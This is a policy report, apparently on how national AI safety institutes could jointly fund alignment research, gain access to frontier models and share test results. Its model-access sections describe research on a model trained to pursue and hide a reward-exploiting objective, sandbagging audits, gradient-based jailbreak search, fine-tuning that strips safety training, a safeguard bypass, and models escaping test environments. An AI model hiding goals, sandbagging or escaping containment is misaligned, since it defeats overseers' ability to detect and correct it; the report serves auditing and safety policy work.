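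Joint purchasing would be most useful to AI institutes for things they all need in the same form, such as cloud computing, secure storage or licences for test data. It is less suitable for open-ended research, because nobody can specify the result precisely in advance.

### An example with £100 million

Suppose five states, A to E, together contribute £100 million to a research programme. Their contributions are unequal, like the budgets of the national AI institutes.

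Every project costs £1 million. There are 100 strong proposals, of which 80 come from B and D, where most of the specialists work. Each state also has plenty of ordinary proposals, each worth half as much as a strong one. The table shows what each state pays and where the money is spent.

| £ million | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong proposals (number) | 8 | 45 | 8 | 35 | 4 |
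| Received from a merit-only fund | 8 | 45 | 8 | 35 | 4 |
| Received with full geographic return | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Received with a minimum return of 0.8 | 32 | 30 | 16 | 18 | 4 |
| Spent at home under task-sharing | 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The merit-only fund supports all 100 strong proposals. With full geographic return, A has to spend £40 million at home but has only 8 strong proposals, so the other £32 million goes to ordinary ones. C and E have the same problem on a smaller scale, while 20 strong proposals in B and 25 in D get no funding.

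A minimum return of 0.8 guarantees the states a total of £80 million and leaves £20 million to award on merit. In this example, B and D each receive half of that £20 million.

| Rule | Strong projects | Ordinary projects | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Minimum return of 0.8 | 68 | 32 | 84 |
| Full geographic return | 55 | 45 | 77.5 |
| Task-sharing, all states do the same kind of work | 55 | 45 | 77.5 |
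| Task-sharing, A provides the computing | 70 | 30 | 85 |

Task-sharing gives the same result as full geographic return if every state does the same kind of research, but it can do better if states take on different tasks. Suppose computing makes up 30% of the cost of every project and A can provide it as cheaply as anyone else. A spends £30 million on computing for all 100 projects and £10 million on its own researchers. The others no longer pay for computing, so B can support about 36 projects instead of 25, and D about 14 instead of 10. The programme now includes 70 strong projects, without any state sending money abroad.

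The merit-only fund is still the best for research, but A pays £40 million and gets £8 million back, so its finance minister may object. If A halved its contribution, the fund would have £80 million and could support 80 strong projects, which is still slightly better than full geographic return. If A left, the fund would have £60 million and the result would be much worse. In this example, a merit-only fund is better than full geographic return unless it causes A to cut its contribution by more than £22.5 million.

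A government that cares mainly about the findings has less reason to object, since it can use published results wherever the work was done. In ESA, by contrast, governments are partly buying business for their aerospace companies.

The example also leaves out later effects. Ordinary projects in A and C may train people who write strong proposals five years later, and research concentrated in two countries may repeat the same mistakes. The states could reserve 10% of the budget for new teams in A, C and E. Even if all of those projects were ordinary, the total value would fall only from 100 to 95. For open alignment research, a merit-based fund with a small reserve for new teams looks like the best choice. Task-sharing is better where states have different things to offer, such as computers, languages or secure buildings.

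### The Alignment Project

The British institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the original partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research charity CIFAR, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

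By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI had added £5.6 million, and Microsoft and the Australian AI Safety Institute had also joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money went to about 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

The governments did all of this without a treaty. The partners announced their first awards less than seven months after opening the competition. The Generation IV forum took much longer to reach its first project.

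#### Who chooses the projects

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, and the fund did not guarantee any country a share. Applicants first sent a short proposal. Researchers at the AI Security Institute judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Of these, 101 were shortlisted and 60, about one in 13 of all applications, received money.

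Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Sponsors had no part in the final assessment because they could easily become attached to proposals they had helped to write. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that a separate panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions.

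However, the partners did not fully pool their money. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could score applications by its own criteria and use its own grant agreement. In that respect the project resembles a virtual common pot, except that funders can support researchers in other countries. New partners can join easily because they do not have to accept another government's accounting rules, but two teams in the same programme may have different rights and duties.

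The awards were also quite concentrated, with grants going to eight of the 42 countries that applications came from. One would expect this of a merit-based fund, although the public figures do not show how many good proposals came from the other 34.

#### Who owns the results

The standard agreement used by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lets researchers keep what they owned before the project and own what they produce during it. In return, DSIT gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the results to support other projects. It can pass this licence on to others and sell products that contain the results.

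Only the ministry receives this licence. Canada or Australia would have to ask Britain for a sublicence, or obtain rights through its own agreement with a grant recipient. This would matter for unpublished data or a tool that a team wanted to sell, though hardly for papers and open software. A framework agreement should therefore give every contributing government the same licence automatically.

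Researchers did not get a general right to publish. The AI Security Institute told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the funder, and that companies with venture capital might face additional restrictions. Private investors in the coalition can fund companies in exchange for shares, while universities and charities receive ordinary grants.

The payment terms favour the funder, because the ministry pays monthly, after the recipient has done the work and paid for it. Recipients submit a claim by the tenth working day of the next month, and the ministry pays within 30 days of approving it. A team that spends £80,000 a month could easily have to cover £200,000 before the first payment arrives. A large university can cover that, but a new charity may not be able to. The institute said it would consider an advance payment in exceptional cases.

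Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. The ministry can also suspend payments or demand money back if it considers a project's progress unsatisfactory. These rules protect taxpayers, but they make it hard to offer a researcher a secure job. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last only 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Several prospective applicants asked how they could recruit staff in that time, and the institute replied that they could include recruitment in the timetable.

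The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* states that applicants cannot negotiate the ministry's terms. Fixed terms save a lot of legal work when 60 teams need agreements at once.

#### Computing power

AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Applicants could also request dedicated hardware if their work needed extra security. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was also contributing computing resources. The project's website mentions credits for using models through a company's interface.

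The £5 million in credits helps university researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford, but it is small compared with what developers spend. If all of it were divided equally among the 60 projects, each would receive about £83,000. That is enough for many experiments on open-weight models, but not for training anything close to a frontier model.

#### Why there was no second round in 2026

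In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* repeated this. But the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

Staff changes may be part of the explanation. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research. Other members of the institute's alignment team joined him. That team had run the Alignment Project, and its researchers had acted as sponsors for the applicants, so a second round would have been difficult without them.

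A lack of money seems a less likely explanation. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the second round should have opened that summer, before the announcement, so the promise doesn't show what the institute could afford at the time.

Irving's new organisation, now called Resolution, reported a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Private donors can therefore also fund this research, and governments may lose staff to the organisations those donors support.

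Successful applicants had no promise of further support, and researchers who had spent months preparing for a second round could not insist on one. A framework agreement could reduce this problem if several governments committed money for, say, four years and could take turns running the competition. The programme would then depend less on one team in London.

### When AI developers pay

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS also contribute. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and AWS's parent company, Amazon, is a major investor in Anthropic.

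Governments have good reasons to accept help from AI developers. Developers create the risks the research is meant to reduce, so it is reasonable for them to pay part of the cost. They also have computing power and models that universities lack. But researchers who depend on a company's money may avoid questions that could embarrass it, even if nobody asks them to. They may also prefer methods that improve its products to research suggesting it should delay a release.

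The larger problem is that the institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while relying on both companies to support its research fund. A critical test report could make a company less willing to contribute next time. There is no public evidence that this has affected the institute's findings, but an outsider would find such an effect hard to detect.

As a precaution, the institute checks for conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, and the final panel is separate from the staff who advised applicants. OpenAI has less opportunity to influence the choice than its share of the money might suggest. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not create or influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more proposals that reviewers had already approved. A charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the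 money.

This is a good arrangement, but it depends on OpenAI choosing to stay out of the selection, since the programme's rules let each funder apply its own criteria. Each funder can also set the terms of its grant agreements, so a company could in principle ask to see results before publication.

Some members of the advisory board may also have conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted. Sydney Levine is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the grants. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, while the selection board decides on individual grants. The field is small, so many leading experts will have ties to companies or applicants, and excluding all of them would weaken the advice. The institute could still publish who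 withdrew from which discussion.

A joint government fund could set stricter rules from the beginning:

- Companies give money without conditions, and cannot take it back once the competition opens.
- They have no vote on topics or projects and do not see applications.
- All grant recipients use the same agreement, with a right to publish findings that a funder dislikes.
- The fund publishes how much each company gave, in cash and in kind.
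- The officials who raise money from companies have no role in testing their models.

These rules would work better for cash than for computing credits and model access, which a company can usually restrict or withdraw. In October 2026 Britain announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million more, but in credits and model access (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). If they provide the full amount, two-thirds of the laboratory's resources will come from them in a form that only they can supply. The government should get a written commitment from both companies to keep providing access for the length of a project, even if the results are unwelcome.

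Governments could avoid most of these problems by making developers pay a levy. Companies could not threaten to stop paying it, as they can with donations. Britain introduced a levy on gambling companies in April 2025, after critics had complained for years that voluntary donations gave the industry too much influence over research. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body that also supports the Alignment Project, oversees the part of the levy that goes to research.

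An AI levy would be harder to collect from foreign developers. Britain or Canada could charge American developers on their British or Canadian sales, but the companies and the US government would probably object. Each country would also need its own legislation, so voluntary contributions are likely to remain part of any joint fund for some years.

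## Access to model weights

A treaty between Britain, Canada and the United States would not by itself give any of their institutes a frontier model to study, because the weights belong to companies. A government can promise its partners only what it owns or can legally demand from the owner.

States have given international inspectors access to private companies' sites before. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires every member to pass a law that makes its firms admit inspectors to their chemical plants. The United States ratified the convention in 1997 and passed its law the following year. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

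For most frontier models, only the United States could pass and easily enforce a law of this kind. It might have to compensate developers, because the US Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, which the government must pay for if it takes them. Other governments could make testing a condition of selling in their market. The European Union has moved towards this with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Governments of smaller markets have less leverage, since a developer can simply choose not to sell there.

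Without such laws, the institutes depend on what each developer agrees to, and developers can agree to very different things.

### From asking questions to retraining

With *black-box access*, a tester can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Even this can go well beyond what customers get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category the model's written reasoning, earlier versions saved during training, a version that developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the option to switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs.

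*Grey-box access* also gives testers a limited view of the model's internals. They might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or some of the activity in its network. They might also be able to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further, on their own data.

*White-box access* lets testers see everything the model computes, including its *activations* (the numbers the network produces while processing a text) and its *gradients* (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output). Testers can also retrain the model towards any goal they choose. The boundaries between types of access are not fixed, and Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as a white-box method.

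| Research | Least access for useful work | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Black-box, with safeguards off | More precise scores; fine-tuning to bring out abilities that prompts miss |
| Safeguard tests | Black-box, on the product as sold | The filters' verdicts; gradients for building stronger attacks |
| Interpretability (studying how a model works inside) | Activations, and often gradients | Training data, to trace where a behaviour came from |
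| Retraining | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Control over the goal of the training |

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the tester can also see the probability the model gives each successive word, they can multiply these together to calculate the answer's likelihood directly. Each calculation covers only one exact wording, and the model may have thousands of ways to say the same thing, but this method makes rare behaviour much easier to measure.

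Gradients make it more efficient to search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to guess which changes to a prompt might help, whereas a program with access to gradients can calculate which changes are promising. It often finds strings of apparent nonsense that no human tester would think to try. Fine-tuning reveals a different weakness. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training.

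Interpretability can also provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can ask the same question as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but cannot try every question. If a white-box tester found no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model was not adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics. The paper acknowledges that such methods are still imperfect.

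There are still good reasons to use black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the results reflect how the system would behave in use. The tests also work on any model, whatever its internal design. Google went further while lobbying the EU in 2021, claiming that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to check a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is hard to defend for rare or concealed behaviour, because a tester may never try the input that triggers it.

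None of these methods requires the tester to have a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box access*, in which the model stays on the developer's computers and testers remotely run whatever procedures they like on it. In their comparison, this allows every kind of test that full white-box access does, but testers cannot copy the weights. So governments that want to do this research together need to negotiate for the right to run certain procedures, which a developer can grant much more safely than a copy of its model.

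Governments should also negotiate for information and time. Testers who know what a developer left out of the training data, or which tests it has already run, can concentrate on what it may have missed. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the British institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, testers can run the tools they already have, but they can seldom build new ones or repeat a test that went wrong. A drawback of a longer period is that the developer may still be changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

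### An experiment with a hidden objective

The best-known experiment on how access to a model affects auditing is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to have a secret aim and then asked four teams to find it.

The aim concerned *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers trained their model on documents they had written about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model went on to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

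The teams had up to three days and did not know what they were looking for. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

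This is suggestive, but one team's failure is thin evidence. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more. It may have been largely the data, since anyone who found the documents about reward models could learn the answer from them. In a follow-up study, the researchers, who by then knew the answer, found that some useful methods needed little access. For example, the model did not reveal its secret when it answered as an assistant, but could reveal it when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. Most chat services do not let customers do that, though a developer could easily allow it.

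Later studies support some kinds of deeper access more than others. In the British institute's auditing game on sandbagging, the testers could not reliably tell which models were hiding their ability. Black-box methods failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Methods that used the model's internal activity looked more promising. Fine-tuning worked best at bringing out hidden ability, and a single correct example of the task restored full performance. However, fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

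*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is less favourable to white-box tools. It consists of 56 models in which the researchers planted hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools and did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to write many varied prompts. Interpretability tools helped in some cases. Human experts might use such tools better than an agent does, but an institute should not assume that access to a model's internals will tell it much unless it also has people who can interpret them.

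Together, the studies make a fairly strong case for access to fine-tuning and information about training data, and a weaker one for current interpretability work. Institutes could ask for the first two without asking for the weights.

### The access that governments have

In April 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). The institute then helped test the safeguards of Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model for general use. Before Fable 5 launched in June, the American government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards. None found a method that worked across a wide range of requests.

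The American institute, CAISI, is in a different position because it belongs to the government that has authority over the developers. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover targeted research as well as testing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Staff from other parts of the government can join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The announcement does not mention any right to inspect or retrain the models.

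In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month. Embedded evaluators could have white-box access without the weights leaving the company, and they could follow a model throughout training instead of seeing it for a week at the end. However, neither pledge obliges the company to admit foreign civil servants. The companies would still choose whom to invite, as they would under the Paris Call's similar but weaker commitment to independent evaluators.

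#### Sharing access and results with a partner

Suppose the British institute is testing an unreleased model and its Canadian counterpart wants to take part. The British institute cannot share its access, because doing so would normally break its agreement with the developer. The joint British and American tests of 2024 were possible because the companies had given both institutes access.

Test results are easier to share than weights, because the institute produces them itself. How freely it may share them depends on what it has promised the developer and on what a report contains. A description of the test method reveals little about the developer. A partner government would urgently want a report that the model can help an amateur attack a power station, but the same report might describe a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, or details of how it built the model.

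Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said after the Mythos evaluation that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Much of what they wanted was probably in the first category. For the rest, the simplest solution is to get the developer's consent before the tests begin. The developer's agreement with the institute could name the partners entitled to see serious findings, give the developer a few days to correct errors and start on a fix, and let the institute remove trade secrets from the version it sends abroad.

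A group of institutes could negotiate one agreement with each developer. Ten institutes signing separately with five developers would need 50 agreements, probably with different terms on what they could share, while a group would need only five. Developers would have less paperwork and one set of security rules, but they could no longer use one institute's terms to bargain with another.

### Export controls

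Even a developer willing to share its weights abroad may need its government's permission. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export advanced AI chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced models. The licence requirement for weights applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones.

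The rule divided countries into three tiers. The first was exempt from licensing, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal (Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026)). Companies that stored the most advanced weights abroad had to meet strict security conditions. These terms might have been quite workable for joint research among close allies. The second exception would also have lifted controls on many models fairly soon, since open-weight models have been only months behind on some tests.

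Companies never had to comply in full because in May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. A year later, Congress's audit office found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). Commerce planned to formally repeal the original rule by the end of September 2026. Until the repeal takes effect, officials could start enforcing the rule again without writing a new one.

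The US government did not need this rule to cut off foreign users. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

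The order went further than the 2025 rule in two ways that matter to testers. It covered use of the models, so even black-box access from London counted. It also depended on nationality, not just location, so a British tester could not have avoided it by flying to San Francisco. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic's statement lists the British institute among those that had tested Fable's safeguards but mentions no exemption for it.

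The reason for the order may also affect how developers treat testers. The government acted after a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. If a product can be taken off the market over one disputed finding, developers have a reason to limit what outsiders can find. Clear rules on how to respond to a bad result would make it easier for developers to give testers access. Anthropic asked for a fair and transparent process set out in law.

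The US government first let Anthropic supply Mythos to some approved organisations, then lifted the export controls on 30 June (Gold, 2026, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The controls had lasted less than three weeks, but many evaluations are shorter than that. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a few approved partners at first. OpenAI objected to making this a lasting arrangement.

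#### The G7's "trusted partners"

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met in Évian, France. At the meeting, they discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models (first reported by Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

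The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China (The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). President Macron expected progress on access within weeks. He argued that broader access was in America's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

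The scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended. Two weeks later the United States lifted the controls, which removed the most pressing reason for the scheme. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, which suggests that allies still had no dependable right of access.

The scheme would not give researchers the kind of access they need. A bank can look for flaws in its own software by asking a model questions, but an institute studying sandbagging needs to switch off the model's safeguards, read its reasoning and retrain it. Governments could build on the scheme by adding a separate category for public testing bodies, with deeper access and a promise of notice before any suspension.

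### Theft, trade secrets and liability

Developers have their own reasons for caution. Deeper access lets a dishonest or careless tester steal or leak more. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders have worked out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it outputs, and that activations and gradients might let them reconstruct some of the weights. A tester's notes can also be dangerous if they describe how to get past the safeguards.

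The risk of a leak also grows with the number of testers. If, for illustration, ten institutes each independently had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. A developer that trusts every member of a group may therefore still not want to give all of them access.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may pose less risk than a company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This is reasonable for private auditors whose business depends on discretion, but less reassuring for officials of a foreign government, which might have an intelligence service interested in the model or a national champion that competes with the developer.

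American trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer needs a confidentiality agreement with everyone it gives access to. Public bodies are also subject to freedom-of-information laws. Britain's has exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive information, but the laws of other member countries may differ. A group of institutes would have to promise the developer protection that holds even in the member country whose law requires the most disclosure.

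Financial auditors manage similar problems by signing confidentiality clauses, agreeing the terms of each audit in advance and following legal rules on conflicts of interest. A company can sue an auditor that breaks these promises, but foreign governments, like international laboratories, are often immune from lawsuits. An access agreement should therefore include a waiver of immunity or binding arbitration, as well as a cap on damages that a finance ministry could accept. Without a cap, a small state could face a claim for the loss of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop.

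The agreement should also settle who compensates outsiders harmed by a test. If a model escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital might have a claim against the institute that ran the test, the developer that removed the safeguards, or the owner of the test computers. It should not have to sue in three countries to find out which of them is liable. The agreement could require whoever controls the test computers to pay first, and let that party recover money from the developer if the developer had concealed a known danger.

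### Containment

Such accidents are a realistic concern, because models have already got out of poorly isolated test environments and broken into outside systems. After these incidents, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October 2026 about models with advanced cyber abilities.

The scientists proposed an international body to set standards for containment and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)). They wanted frontier models to be *air-gapped* at first, meaning run on computers with no connection to outside networks. They also wanted independent oversight, because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier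 that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

The letter called on organisations that test or develop such models to adopt strict containment immediately. National institutes, which often test models with the safeguards off, would have to meet the same standard as the companies. A shared standard would help them cooperate, since a developer or partner could check a certificate instead of inspecting each institute's computers.

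However, air-gapping makes it harder to share access. A tester in Ottawa cannot remotely query a model that has no outside connection, and would have to travel to it or send the tests to someone on site. This may be worth the trouble for the most dangerous cyber tests, but it would probably be excessive for a study of how a model answers medical questions in French. The standard should therefore depend on what the model can do and what the test requires it to do.

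### Ways to study a closed model

Institutes can get round many of these obstacles, but every route costs them something.

#### Visiting the developer

Testers can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, using machines the company controls. They can then have full white-box access with little risk of the weights leaking. They can also ask the engineers questions, which may save days of guessing. Other industries routinely screen and escort visitors and provide rooms for reading secret documents.

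When government researchers work at the developer's site, the developer can watch them. It might learn the test questions or see which weaknesses interest a government. Travel is expensive for institutes in Nairobi or Seoul, and few of their specialists can spend months in California. The developer also has to provide staff and space, so it will probably limit the number of visitors.

#### A secure facility outside the company

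A developer could instead place a copy of the weights in a facility run by one or more governments. Researchers could then work for months, keep their tests secret from the developer, and repeat each other's experiments. This arrangement gives researchers the most independence and is the best for long studies of one model.

Developers have the most reason to resist handing over a copy of their model weights, because it gives thieves another copy to steal. Sending the weights to a facility outside the United States might also require an export licence. Developers might be more willing to hand over an older model, which has less commercial value but is still useful for much alignment research.

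#### Remote access and tests run by the host

Under remote access, the model stays with the developer and testers send it instructions over a secure connection. Some companies already let customers fine-tune models this way. A broader version could give institutes de facto white-box access from their own offices and cost much less than regular visits.

But no developer could safely allow every instruction. Casper and colleagues note that a small sample of the weights may reveal little, while some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Developers would need to refuse certain requests, and a tester would want an independent party to judge whether a refusal was justified. Hardware that keeps data encrypted during use could protect both the model and the test questions, but Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools are not yet efficient enough for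 reliable large-scale use.

In a more restrictive version, the host runs the tests. The partner develops its test software on a mock version of the model, then submits it. The developer, or an institute with access, runs it on the real model and sends back the results. This would work even if the model is air-gapped. It suits a fixed set of questions but is poor for exploration, where researchers choose each test based on the last result. The teams in the hidden-objective experiment would have found it very slow. The partner also has to trust the host to run the test properly and report everything, so it should ask for complete logs.

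#### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers using an open-weight model have full white-box access, can retrain the model as often as they like, and can publish everything. They can also plant a flaw in it, as in the auditing games, to test whether their methods find it.

Some results from open models carry over to closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. But researchers cannot learn from an open model what a particular closed model can do, or whether its developer's filters work. Open models also often lack the information about training data that was so useful in the hidden-objective experiment, because many developers publish the weights without the data.

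| Route | What it permits | What it loses | Under an order like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the developer | Full white-box work, help from engineers | Secrecy of the tests, time, travel costs | Closed to foreign staff |
| Secure facility | Long, independent studies | Safety of a single copy of the weights | Closed to foreign staff |
| Remote access | Most methods, from the institute's own offices | Procedures that could reveal the weights | Closed to foreign staff |
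| Tests run by the host | Fixed tests, even on an air-gapped model | Exploration, direct control of the test | Possible if Americans run them and may share the results |
| Open-weight stand-in | Any method, full publication | Findings about the closed model itself | Open |

The last column assumes that a future order would have the same scope and no exemption for allied institutes. Only the two routes that give the least direct contact with closed models would remain open under such an order. A group of institutes could therefore do most of its development on open-weight models and write its tests so that a host can run them without help. It could reserve visits and remote access for cases where a result needs explaining, such as a sudden drop in a model's score.

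Developers might accept this more easily than a general right to white-box access, because most requests would need only a few days of computer time. The agreement would have to specify which results entitle the institutes to investigate further. If a model seemed to be hiding an ability, the developer could be required to let the institutes fine-tune the model within a week and visit within a month, and to postpone the release until the institutes had reported. The postponement would be the hardest condition to obtain, since it could cost the company far more than the tests.

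## Sharing classified findings

Even if a developer lets an institute share test results abroad, the government that ran the test may *classify* them, making them legally secret. The institute can then give them only to people with security clearance, on approved computers, in countries that have promised to protect the results.

### Why a test result becomes secret

A 2009 presidential order sets the American rules for most secrets. Officials may classify information if its release could damage national security and it concerns one of several listed subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in infrastructure. They mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage they expect. Britain has two such levels, Secret and Top Secret, above its ordinary level, Official.

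An AI test can easily produce information of this kind. If a model corrects a user's mistakes in making a nerve agent, the record of the test is also a set of instructions. Someone else could copy a successful cyberattack from its logs.

Results can also reveal what a government knows. Whoever grades a model's answers about weapon design needs the correct answers, so the answer key may be secret even if all the model's answers are wrong. The choice of tasks in a cyber test can be just as revealing. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that keeping a test secret stops adversaries from working out which attacks the US government can and can't detect.

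Some results are dangerous only for a while. For example, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is useful to attackers until the developer blocks it. During a cyber test, a model might find an unknown flaw in real software, such as the code that runs a router used by hospitals in many countries. Governments do not always want such flaws fixed, because their intelligence agencies can use them for spying. Britain and the United States have published procedures for deciding whether to tell the manufacturer. A partner cannot assume that it will hear about every flaw a test uncovers.

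Harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. A list of the ten laboratory tasks in which models help beginners most would interest a terrorist, even if every task came from a textbook. American rules let officials classify a compilation like this.

Officials may not classify a result to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, and they can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. OpenAI's tests of its own models therefore normally cannot be classified.

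### Classified testing in the United States

In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings together the American agencies that know most about weapons and cyberattacks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, including ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

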